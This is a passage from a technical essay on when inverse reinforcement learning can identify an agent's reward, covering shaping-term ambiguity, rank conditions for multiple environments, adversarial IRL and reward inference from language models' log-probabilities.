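Hence c' − c = V(s) − γ·E[V(s')], which is a shaping term. If the observer sees only one of several equally good actions, small changes to the addition reveal the others. Enough known additions therefore let the observer identify a strictly optimal demonstrator's reward up to shaping, as is possible for a single soft-optimal demonstrator without them. The additions turn the inequalities into equations and fix the scale, since an agent that values room 2 at 100 will not switch to room 1 for a bonus of 50. They also fix the scale for a soft-optimal demonstrator whose λ is unknown. In environment A, raising the reward in room 2 by 1 increases the log-odds of going there by 0.5/λ, so the observer can solve for λ.

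*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) also splits the reward into a task part and a part common to all tasks, and concludes from experiments that a variety of tasks is key to learning a meaningful reward. This is compatible with the proof. A learner trained on one task can put some of that task's reward in the common part, and a second task can reveal the error because the same common part must also fit another goal. But a shaping term in the common part fits all of the goals equally well, so adding tasks cannot reveal it.

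### Episodes that end at the goal

In many tasks the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. For example, a robot told to fetch a cup stops once it has the cup. The proof assumes that the dynamics are fixed, but in these tasks they change with the goal, because each goal has a different state that ends the episode.

Suppose that agents in environment A still get 1 for each step that begins in room 2, but one of them has the task of reaching room 1, where it gets a known bonus of 1 and the episode ends. Starting in room 2, a soft-optimal agent with this task and λ = 1 switches rooms with probability 0.38. Under the false common reward (1, 2, 1, 0) it would switch with probability 0.22, so an observer can reject the false reward. The probabilities differ because the shaping term subtracts 1 from the reward for leaving room 2 and makes up for this with extra rewards in room 1, which the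 agent never gets if the episode ends on arrival.

This depends on knowing what reaching the goal is worth. If the bonus is unknown, a bonus of 2 makes up for the missing rewards and the false common reward fits again. It also depends on discounting. The shaping terms along a path of n steps from s to the goal g add up to v(s) − γⁿv(g). If γ is below 1, this sum depends on n, so a false reward can change how quickly the agent goes to the goal. If γ = 1, the sum is v(s) − v(g) for every path, and behaviour stays the same.

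### Why the ambiguity is often harmless

If the dynamics stay the same, the observer can use the false rewards to predict what agents with new goals will do. Suppose a third agent in environment A values being in room 1 three times as much as the second agent does, and being in room 2 as much as the first does. Its true reward is three times (1, 1, 0, 0) plus (0, 0, 1, 1), or (3, 3, 1, 1). An observer who combines the two false rewards in the same way gets (7, 11, 1, −3). This differs from the true reward by the shaping term for v = (8, 0), so under both rewards the agent heads for room 1 with probability 0.73.

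Sums and multiples of shaping terms are also shaping terms. An observer can therefore infer many rewards in one environment, each off by its own shaping term, and then add, average or rescale them. The policy that results from the new reward will still be correct.

The predictions fail once the dynamics change. In environment B, the false rewards for "be in room 2" and "be in room 1" both wrongly predict a preference for "switch" in room 1. The observer would make the same mistake for every goal, so agreement between the predictions for different goals would not be evidence that they are right.

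### Language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The dynamics are simple because the chosen token is just appended to the text. After "The color of the sky", choosing "is" always leads to "The color of the sky is". This description doesn't include the reward, which researchers have to infer from data.

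Prompts set different goals, such as translating a sentence or writing a poem, but the dynamics are the same for all of them. The proof therefore applies. Researchers usually take γ = 1 here. Theorem 1 needs γ below 1, but every response ends, so we can calculate the values backwards from the last token instead. The rewards that fit a model's policy π are then

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − v(s').

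Add these up along a response y to a prompt x. The intermediate values cancel, as they do along any path, and v is zero at the end because nothing more can happen, so only the v of the prompt is left:

R(x,y) = λ log π(y|x) + v(x).

The total reward of a response is thus fixed up to a constant, v(x), for each prompt. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, the first has a total reward higher by λ log 2 ≈ 0.69λ. But v(x) can be any number and can differ between prompts. A model may answer "What is 2 + 2?" the same way almost every time and hardly ever write the same poem twice, but this doesn't show that its sums have a higher reward than its poems. More prompts don't help, because each adds another unknown constant. The split of reward between tokens within a response is also undetermined, because v can take any value at the intermediate steps.

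The same ambiguity appears in direct preference optimisation, a widely used method for training a model on people's preferences between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023), which introduced the method, treats two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences between two responses to a prompt and have the same optimal policy. From each class of equivalent rewards, the method picks β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is the model before this training and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. This penalty replaces the entropy term, which is why π_ref appears in the formula. Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so a difference that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect it. The difference would matter to someone who used the rewards to find the prompts that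 a model handles worst.

Several recent papers derive a reward from a language model's logits, which are its scores for the possible next tokens. The logits become probabilities through the same exponential formula that turns a soft-optimal agent's Q-values into its policy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises an argument that any model trained to predict the next token therefore contains a general reward model, provided that its training text is close to optimal behaviour. *LC-ERD* (2026) gives a proof that the logits are the soft Q-values of an inverse reinforcement learning problem. The reward is ambiguous because the probabilities don't determine the logits uniquely. As with Q-values, adding the same number to all the logits after a given piece of text changes the rewards calculated from them, but not the probabilities or the fit to the training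 data. The proof in *LC-ERD* shows that two optimisation problems have the same set of solutions, but that set contains all of these shifted versions, and a particular model's logits are just one of them.

### Experiments on language models' rewards

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested whether a reward inferred from demonstrations can improve the model it came from. They proved that with γ = 1, ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method, so the log-probability of each token under the fine-tuned model is a reward, unique up to shaping. They fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example responses. They then trained the models further, using as the reward this log-probability minus the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. With GPT-4o as the judge,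 the further-trained Llama model beat the version that was only fine-tuned in 60.6 percent of comparisons on one set of test prompts and 62.5 percent on a harder set.

Li and colleagues also tried two simpler rewards. One was the log-probability alone, and the other added back the value terms V(s) − V(s'). As defined, these rewards differ by exactly a shaping term, so they should have the same optimal policy. Yet on the first set of prompts, Llama won 49.8 percent of comparisons after training on the log-probability and 58.8 percent after training on the version with value terms. The other three models showed gaps of about 8 to 13 points in the same direction. The theorem is about the optimal policy, which a training run of limited length may not reach. The choice among equivalent rewards can therefore matter in practice even when the dynamics don't change.

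Li and colleagues illustrate their reward with an overtime pay calculation. When they changed a correct multiplication by 1.2 to a multiplication by 2.2, the wrong digit received a low reward and most other tokens kept their rewards. Locating the error this way is useful for training, but it isn't evidence that the model's "real" reward is at that digit, because another choice of v would move the penalty to the end of the answer and fit the same probabilities.

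Another difficulty is that the log-probability is a good reward only for an agent whose objective also includes an entropy term, which rewards randomness. Without that term, the agent would always choose the most predictable token. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this tendency a triviality bias and corrects for it by comparing a model trained on good examples of the task with a general one.

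Other experiments start from a model whose training reward the researchers know, and check whether they can recover it. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small models (70 and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward that scores the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic ones. The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. When they used the smaller model's inferred reward for a new round of training, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4 to 6.2 percent, close to the 6.7 percent reached with the original reward.

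The fitting ran for 60 rounds, and each produced a different reward. Joselowitz and colleagues show eight of these rewards that classify about equally well but give quite different scores. Some penalise toxic text heavily, and others mainly reward harmless text. In a run that failed, the average scores for the two kinds of text were about 406 and 407. The roughly 400 points common to both averages mean nothing, because the fitting uses only differences between scores.

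Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety among the eight rewards as a strength because, they argue, it reflects how human preferences vary. I don't think the experiment supports this. The model had been trained on one classifier, so the variety comes from the fitting rather than from differences between people.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) measured the ambiguity. They again trained models against a toxicity classifier and collected pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original. From these they inferred a probability distribution over rewards, updating it in five rounds with new pairs each time. They measured its width by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it was −196 with one round of inference and −897 with five. The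 narrowing also improved training. When they trained the original model on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive fragments that broke off abruptly. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward, without this problem.

The drop from −196 to −897 is smaller than it looks. If each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal representation of a text has its own weight in the reward, the variance of a typical weight falls by about 29 percent. Dividing the data into five rounds adds no information, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer when all the data arrive at once. Any narrowing must therefore come from additional pairs or from the approximations in the calculation.

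The experiment cannot detect a constant added to the reward for each prompt. Bou and colleagues treat a whole response as a single action, so the only possible shaping term is a function of the prompt, and it cancels when they compare two responses to that prompt. They also assume that the reward depends only on the response, which rules out such a term in advance. That assumption is correct here because the toxicity classifier took only the response as input. For a model whose training reward is unknown, the distribution over rewards could become very narrow around ones that incorrectly indicate which prompts the model handles well.

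In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by focusing on pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. For these pairs, their method requires a larger gap between the two scores or gives errors more weight. They used 20,000 pairs from a model with 410 million parameters and measured the distance between each inferred reward and the true one. This distance ignores scale and added constants and ranges from 0 (identical) to 2.

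| Method | Chance of scoring a non-toxic text above a toxic one | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy method | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found from true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures found from small score gaps | 0.922 | 0.822 |

In Patel and colleagues' figures, the version without true labels is the best classifier of the three but the furthest from the true reward, although they write that it comes closest. Someone auditing a model with an unknown reward could compare the versions only by classification performance, and would choose the wrong method.

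They also prove that the stricter demands shrink the set of rewards that fit, but a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. The researchers choose the size of the required gap, and the model's behaviour gives no reason to think that its own reward meets that requirement.

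## When dynamics vary and the goal is fixed

An observer who watches a soft-optimal demonstrator in one environment can identify the reward only up to a shaping term, v(s) − γ·E[v(s')]. The expectation in this term depends on the dynamics, so another environment has a different set of shaping terms. If the demonstrator has the same goal in both, the observer can reject every reward that fits only one of the two policies. Any two remaining rewards differ by a shaping term common to both environments, and there may be very few of these.

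In environment A, with γ = 0.5, a function v gives the shaping term (0.5v(1), v(1) − 0.5v(2), 0.5v(2), v(2) − 0.5v(1)), in the usual order of room 1 "stay", room 1 "switch", room 2 "stay" and room 2 "switch". In environment B, where neither action leaves the room, a function w gives (0.5w(1), 0.5w(1), 0.5w(2), 0.5w(2)), so both actions in a room get the same addition. A shaping term of A has this property only if 0.5v(1) = v(1) − 0.5v(2), which means v(1) = v(2). The only shaping terms A and B share are therefore constants.

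### Solving the two-room example

The false reward (1, 2, 1, 0) fits the demonstrator's behaviour in A. In B, however, it predicts "switch" in room 1 with probability 0.73, whereas the demonstrator chooses it with probability 0.5. Over 100 visits to room 1, that is about 73 presses against 50, with a standard deviation of about 5, so even a short log would be enough to rule out the false reward.

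The observer can solve a set of linear equations instead of trying out candidates one by one. By Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, the reward in each environment equals λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s')], where the policy π, the value function V and the dynamics that determine s' are specific to that environment. Because the reward is the same in both environments, the two expressions are equal, which gives one linear equation for each state and action. The unknowns are V_A and V_B, the values of the two rooms in environments A and B. With λ = 1, the right-hand side is log π_B(a|s) − log π_A(a|s), which the observer can measure.

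| Equation for | V_A(1) | V_A(2) | V_B(1) | V_B(2) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 "stay" | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Room 1 "switch" | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Room 2 "stay" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.22 |
| Room 2 "switch" | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.28 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives 0.5V_A(1) − 0.5V_A(2) = −0.5, so V_A(2) − V_A(1) = 1. Subtracting the third row from the fourth gives the same result.

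In B the buttons do nothing and the demonstrator presses each equally often, so it doesn't care which one it presses. Its preference for "switch" in room 1 of A must then come entirely from where the button leads. That preference is 0.5 in log-odds. Since the benefit arrives one step later and is discounted by γ = 0.5, room 2 must be worth 0.5/0.5 = 1 more than room 1.

The level of the values is still unknown. If we set V_A(1) = 0 and V_A(2) = 1, Theorem 1 gives the rewards (−0.97, −0.97, 0.03, 0.03). Adding 0.97 to each gives the true reward, (0, 0, 1, 1).

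### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) w(s') = w'(s) − γ' Σ T'(s'|s,a) w'(s') for all s and a

holds only when at least one of the functions w and w' is constant. Here T and γ belong to the first environment and T' and γ' to the second. The two sides are a shaping term of the first environment and one of the second, so the definition says that the pair has only constant shaping terms in common. (If one function is constant, the other must be too.)

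Their Theorem 2 covers two policies, one from each environment in a value-distinguishing pair. Either no single reward makes both policies soft-optimal, or the reward is identified up to a constant. The proof generalises the table above. Equating the two expressions for the reward gives a linear system in the two value functions. Any two solutions differ by a solution of the same system with zeros on the right-hand side, which has only constant solutions by the definition of value-distinguishing. The value functions are therefore known up to a constant, and the reward follows from Theorem 1.

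The definition is hard to check directly because it concerns all pairs of functions. Rolland and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent condition that a computer can check. For each action a, let T_a and T'_a be the transition matrices of the two environments, and write down the block (I − γT_a, I − γ'T'_a). Stacking these blocks for all the actions gives a matrix with |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if

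rank of this matrix = 2|S| − 1.

The rank is the number of independent columns. It can't reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward raises both value functions and changes neither policy. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. If it is lower, the observer can change the value functions in another way and get a second reward that fits both policies but differs from the first by more than a constant. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. For A and B the rank is 3, as required.

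Watching the demonstrator twice in A gives a rank of only 2, because the second half of the matrix repeats the first. Different dynamics don't always help either. For example, pairing B with an environment where both buttons always take the agent to the other room also gives a rank of 2, because the agent's choice doesn't affect where it goes in either environment. The observer learns that the agent is indifferent between the buttons, but nothing about which room it likes. The environments need to differ in how the agent's choice affects where it goes. Layout can also affect how much a single environment reveals about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two gridworlds with the same reward features, one of which leaves a strictly larger set of possible rewards than the other.

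Neither λ nor the policies appear in the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues show that the same condition, with the same matrix, applies when another strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) penalty on the demonstrator's policy replaces the entropy term in its objective. Only the formula for the recovered reward changes. The result does not extend to a strictly optimal agent, or to one that usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random, because their choices don't show how much better one action is than another.

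If two environments are not enough, the observer can add more. With three, the matrix has 3|S| columns and its rank must be 3|S| − 1. Each further environment adds |S| to both numbers. Suppose there is a room 3 that nobody can enter or leave in A or B. The observer can then add any number to the rewards in room 3 without affecting the fit. A third environment in which "switch" moves the agent between rooms 2 and 3 removes this freedom, because the agent now has to choose between the two rooms.

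### Dynamics estimated from data

In practice the observer has to estimate the transition matrices, and small errors can make the rank condition appear to hold when it doesn't. Suppose "switch" fails 20 percent of the time in some environment, and the observer estimates failure rates of 19 and 21 percent from two separate logs of it. With these estimates the matrix has rank 3, which satisfies the condition, but the true rank is 2 because both logs come from the same environment.

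The remedy is to ask how far the matrix is from having a lower rank. Its singular values measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. One is always zero because of the constants, so the second smallest, σ, is the one to look at. Theorem 8 of Rolland and colleagues says that if each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one (in the spectral norm, which is the most that the error can stretch a vector of length 1), then the true matrices satisfy the rank condition provided that

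σ > ε √(2|A|) max(γ, γ').

With two actions and γ = 0.5, this reduces to σ > ε. For A and B, σ is 0.29, so identification is guaranteed if the errors are below 0.29. In the example with the two logs, σ is 0.005 and the errors are 0.02, so the test correctly gives no guarantee. Pairing A with the environment in which the two controls swap effects is more informative than pairing it with B, because σ is then 1.

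Rolland and colleagues also bound the number of observations needed to reach a given ε. For two rooms and ε = 0.29, the bound requires about 160 uses of each action, spread evenly over the rooms, for 95 percent confidence in one environment. For 100 states and ε = 0.1, it requires about 4.5 million uses of each action. The bound grows with the square of the number of states, but it covers the worst case, and real problems may need far less data.

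Even when the environments pass the test, the inferred reward may be inaccurate. Cao and colleagues note that accuracy depends on the ratio of the largest singular value to the second smallest. Suppose that the second environment is A with a "switch" that fails with probability q. The rank condition holds for any q above zero, but to find the difference in value between the rooms, the observer has to multiply a combination of estimated log-probabilities by 2/q, which multiplies any errors in them by the same factor. The factor is 2 in B, where "switch" always fails, and 20 if "switch" fails one time in ten. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which conditions derived for exactly known policies do not guarantee that a reward inferred from finite data will transfer.

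### Testing whether the goal is shared

We cannot refute soft-optimality with a policy from one environment, but with policies from two environments we can test whether a single reward explains both. The linear system has |S||A| equations, of which only 2|S| − 1 are independent when the rank condition holds. The remaining |S||A| − 2|S| + 1 equations are checks, and if the policies violate any of them, no single reward explains both.

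The two-room example allows one check of whether the reward is the same in A and B. If it is, the log-odds of pressing "switch", summed over both rooms, must be equal in the two environments. In A, the log-odds in room 1 include half the value gained by going to room 2, and the log-odds in room 2 include half the value lost by leaving it. These terms cancel in the sum, leaving only the immediate rewards of the two buttons. In B, the log-odds depend only on immediate rewards. For the true demonstrator, the sum is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in A and 0 + 0 = 0 in B.

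With finite logs, the sums will never match exactly. After 1,000 visits to each room in each environment, the difference between the sums has a standard error of about 0.13, so a difference of more than about 0.26 would be evidence against a shared reward.

Consider an agent that likes room 2 but loses 1 point whenever it walks from one room to the other. In A, it loses a point for "switch" in either room, so the sum of the log-odds is −2. In B, it never walks anywhere and the sum is 0, so the test fails. Most people would say that this agent has the same goal in both environments, but its reward written as r(s,a) differs because "switch" carries a penalty in A and not in B. A failed test therefore shows that no single r(s,a) explains both policies, but not whether the agent changed its mind, misunderstood one of the environments, or has a reward that depends on where it lands.

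The test can also pass when the goals differ. If one agent prefers room 2 in A and a different agent prefers room 1 in B, the second agent chooses either action in B with equal probability, as the first would have, so the test passes. In general, the test can't detect a difference between two goals if that difference is the sum of a shaping term for the first environment and one for the second. Such differences fill 2|S| − 1 of the |S||A| dimensions, or three out of four in the two rooms. The test becomes much stricter with more actions. For 18 states and five actions, there are 55 checks, and undetectable differences fill only 35 of 90 dimensions.

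A more worrying case is an agent that doesn't know its environment has changed. Suppose someone locks the door between the rooms, turning A into B, but the demonstrator carries on as before, pressing "switch" with probability 0.62 in room 1 and 0.38 in room 2. The log-odds still add up to zero, so the test passes. Since the buttons do nothing in B, the observer attributes this preference to the buttons themselves and infers the button-pressing reward (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The mathematics is correct, but the demonstrator's policy was not optimal for B.

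Rawat and Rust call it a luxury to be able to run experiments on subjects to see how their behaviour changes in different environments. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one could instead get a second environment by observing a single demonstrator while its environment changes, as often happens in economics and finance. They assume that the demonstrator adapts to each change, so an observer using such data would have to leave out the period before it has adapted.

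### When the learner designs the environments

An experimenter may be able to choose the dynamics, as when a psychologist rebuilds a maze to learn what a mouse likes. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh worked out what a learner can infer in the extreme case where it can choose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions. They assume that the demonstrator is strictly optimal and that its reward depends only on the state.

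"Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" separates two sources of ambiguity. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises because one environment gives the agent too few choices, and observing the agent in more environments can remove it. *Representational* unidentifiability arises because a reward's scale and any constant added to it are unknown, and no choice of environments can determine them. The paper therefore rescales every reward to run from 0 to 1, so (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1).

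An indifferent agent may behave exactly like an agent with preferences in every experiment. An algorithm that always recognised indifferent agents would therefore misjudge some agents that have preferences, so Amin and Singh require their algorithm to be right only about agents that are not indifferent.

The algorithm first finds a best state and a worst state by knockout tournament. It pairs up the states and gives each pair its own copy of environment A, where the agent can either stay in one state or move to the other. The agent's choice shows that it likes the chosen state at least as much as the other. All the pairs fit into one experiment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. With d states, the algorithm finds a best state after about log₂ d experiments, and it finds a worst state in the same way.

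The rest of the algorithm measures how good the other states are relative to the best and worst ones. In each experiment, the agent can never leave the best or worst state. In every other state, it can either stay for good or take a gamble that sends it to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent gambles, its present state is worth at most 1 − α on the rescaled reward, and if it stays, at least that much. The learner then adjusts α and repeats the experiment, halving the range of possible values each time. For example, an agent in a state worth 0.3 will gamble when α is 0.5 and stay when α is 0.75, so the learner narrows α towards 0.7. The learner can do this for all the states at once.

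The total number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), where ε is the largest error the learner will accept. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough. In the two rooms, one experiment in A is enough, because once the learner knows which room the agent prefers, only rescaling remains.

Inferring the reward seems to require many environments when the demonstrator is strictly optimal but only two when it is soft-optimal, because a strictly optimal agent gives one yes-or-no answer per state in these experiments, whereas a soft-optimal agent's choice probabilities measure how much it prefers one action to another. With a long enough log from one environment, these probabilities can be estimated to any precision. But the two results also assume different rewards, since Cao and colleagues, unlike Amin and Singh, allow the reward to depend on the action.

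Few experimenters can choose any dynamics they like. For cases where the choice is limited, Amin and Singh propose a greedy algorithm that always picks the available environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. They prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible algorithm to guarantee nearly as good a result. Their motivating example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a cell x. Another cell, y, lies on that path, so the learner can't tell whether the agent also likes y. If the learner moves the walls so that y is close and x is far away, and the agent then goes to y, the learner can conclude that the agent likes y too.

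They tested the algorithm on mazes with 100 cells, in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner could change a maze only by placing walls. The best reward estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 in at least one cell. After 25 mazes chosen greedily, the largest error was 0.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy algorithm reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

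### Different discount factors

The environment also includes the discount factor, so the second demonstrator can differ from the first in patience alone. The log-odds of going from room 1 to room 2 in A are γ under the true reward and 1 − γ under the false one, which are equal at γ = 0.5. A more patient agent with γ = 0.9 goes to room 2 with probability 0.71 under the true reward and 0.52 under the false one, so also watching this agent would distinguish the two rewards.

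Corollary 5 of Rolland and colleagues covers two demonstrators with the same reward and dynamics but different discount factors γ and γ'. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix that stacks the differences T_a − T_b, for a fixed action a and every other action b, has rank |S| − 1. In other words, any function of the state whose average at the next step does not depend on the action must be constant.

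The proof takes a few lines. If v gives the same shaping term for the first demonstrator as v' does for the second, then

v − v' = T_a(γv − γ'v') for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so T_a(γv − γ'v') must be the same for all actions. By the condition, γv − γ'v' is then a constant c. Averaging a constant over the next state leaves it unchanged, so v − v' also equals c. Since γ ≠ γ', both v and v' must be constant. In A, the two actions lead to different rooms and the condition holds. In B, they have the same effect, so using different discount factors does not help identify the reward.

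Cao and colleagues tried this on a random problem with 10 states and five actions. They fitted a reward to a single policy with γ = 0.95, using gradient descent from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. When they added the policy of a second demonstrator with γ = 0.25, all six runs recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about a tenth as large as those from one policy.

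The observer has to know both discount factors to set up the equations. Rawat and Rust note that economists often assume a value. But they also cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues showing that data from demonstrators with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors.

### Numerical tests of the rank condition

Rolland and colleagues generated pairs of environments with random transition matrices, 18 states and five actions. All 100 random seeds gave the required rank of 2·18 − 1 = 35. This agrees with the theory but does not show that real environments will usually meet the requirement. A random matrix nearly always has the highest possible rank, because a lower rank requires exact coincidences among its entries. Real environments often contain such coincidences, for example when two actions have the same effect or when the agent's actions do not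 affect some part of the state.

Their gridworld, which has more structure, is a square of 100 cells with the actions up, down, left and right. With probability 1 − α the agent moves in the chosen direction, and otherwise it ends up in a random neighbouring cell. The reward depends on the cell and the direction, with a penalty of 30 for moving right, 20 for down, 10 for left and none for up. The two environments had α = 0.2 and α = 0.4 and the same discount factor, 0.9. Each action had the same intended direction in both, but the difference in noise was enough for the rank condition to hold, and the method recovered the reward, including the penalties, up to a constant. It also worked when they changed only the discount factor.

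In another run the reward depended only on the cell. Rolland and colleagues did not build this into the method, but the reward it recovered did not depend on direction. In all of these tests the method received the exact policies and transition matrices. The tests therefore confirm the algebra, but they do not show how well the gridworld reward could be recovered from a log of realistic length, where a small difference in noise may make the estimates unreliable.

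### Variables that no action affects

In many real problems, part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. A shopkeeper decides how much stock to order but can't control the weather, and an investor with a small portfolio can't move the market. Economists call such variables exogenous. Rolland and colleagues define an exogenous variable as one whose next value depends only on its present value, not on the action or the rest of the state. It may still affect everything else, and it may behave differently in each environment. They prove (Corollary 6) that when the state includes such a variable, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

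To see why, suppose that each day in the two rooms is either sunny or rainy, and that the demonstrator gets an extra 10 points for every step on a sunny day, whatever it does. The demonstrator can't affect the weather, so the extra points add the same expected total to every policy and its behavior doesn't change. This is true in A, in B and in any other environment where the demonstrator can't affect the weather, even if some are much sunnier than others.

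Let h be the bonus for each kind of weather, and let v be the expected discounted total of present and future bonuses. Then h = v − γ·E[v'], where v' is the value of v at the next step, so the bonus is a shaping term. The function v differs between environments because it depends on how often the weather changes, but h is the same in all of them, so it is a shaping term they share. If the variable has k possible values, the observer can add a separate constant to the rewards for each value, so the rank for two environments is at most 2|S| − k.

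The ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can influence the variable. An observer who knows how the shopkeeper orders stock in several climates can't tell whether the shopkeeper enjoys sunshine, but doesn't need to know this to predict their orders in another climate. The shopkeeper's taste for sunshine would matter if they could move to a sunnier town, because the weather they experience would then depend on what they do. To predict whether they would move, the observer needs either data from an environment where people can make such a choice or an assumption that restricts the reward in advance, for instance to a combination of a few known features.

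## Restricting the reward instead of varying the dynamics

An observer who sees one demonstrator in one environment can still identify the reward if they know something about its form in advance. The false reward for the two rooms, (1, 2, 1, 0), assigns different values to the two buttons in the same room. An observer who knows that the agent cares only about which room it is in can reject this reward without seeing environment B.

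### Rewards that depend only on the state

Any two rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy differ by a shaping term v(s) − γ·E[v(s')]. If both rewards depend only on the state, their difference does too, so E[v(s')] must be the same for every action. Corollary 3 of Cao and colleagues turns this into a test. Pick any action a₀ and subtract its transition matrix from the matrix of every other action. The policy identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only solutions v of

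(T_a − T_a₀)v = 0 for every action a.

Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition under which two different discount factors identify the reward. It therefore holds in A, where T_switch − T_stay has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and fails in B, where the difference is zero.

When the observer had data from both environments, the data from B only showed that the agent doesn't care which button it presses. The observer now assumes this by requiring the reward to depend only on the state, and the rest of the calculation is the same. The false reward fits the behaviour in A as well as the true reward does, and the observer rejects it only because it depends on the action.

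Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't help an observer infer preferences about variables that no action affects, so the observer still can't tell whether the shopkeeper likes sunshine.

Not every policy is compatible with a state-only reward. Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues says that such a reward exists if and only if some v solves

λ(log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)) = γ Σ (T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a₀)) v(s')

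for every state and action. In A, this means that the log-odds of "switch" must add up to zero over the two rooms. The agent that loses a point for walking fails this test, so the observer can tell that its reward depends on the action. On the grid of 25 cells with four moves, where an agent that walks into a wall stays put, the policy supplies 75 independent numbers and the observer needs only 24 differences in value. The other 51 are checks. With a finite log they will never hold exactly, and Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for v, which makes the inferred reward depend on the action as little as possible.

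### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The best-known method built on this restriction predates the condition above. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that would still work after a change in dynamics, for problems too large for anyone to write down the transition matrices. Their method, usually called AIRL, trains two things against each other. One is a policy that tries to imitate the demonstrator. The other is a classifier, the discriminator, that tries to tell the demonstrator's steps from the imitator's. It computes the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

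D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where π is the imitator's policy and g and h are neural networks. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the imitator in the environment and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator on these records and the demonstrations.
3. Give each step the reward log D − log(1 − D), which works out as f − log π(a|s).
4. Improve the imitator on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

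When the imitator matches the demonstrator, the discriminator does best by giving a probability of one half everywhere, so f = log π(a|s). If f could be any function of state and action, training would end with log π as the reward. In the two rooms, log π is the button-pressing reward, which is useless once the buttons change. But g can't depend on the action, so h has to account for the agent's preference between buttons. In A, the two equations for room 1 give h(2) − h(1) = 1, and substituting this back gives g(2) − g(1) = 1. So g equals the reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant.

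Fu and colleagues prove this for deterministic dynamics, provided that the true reward depends only on the state and that the environment meets the decomposability condition, which requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. Environment A satisfies the condition because room 1 can lead to either room. They also prove that if the true reward is state-only, then any reward that gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must be state-only too.

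Fu and colleagues trained a demonstrator on a known reward, inferred a reward from its demonstrations alone, and tested whether the inferred reward still worked after the dynamics changed. In random environments with 16 states and four actions, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward and gave optimal behaviour under new dynamics, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random. In a small maze, the agent had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right afterwards, and state-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a new gait.

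| What the disabled ant learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
| No reward; a policy copied from the intact ant | −58.8 |

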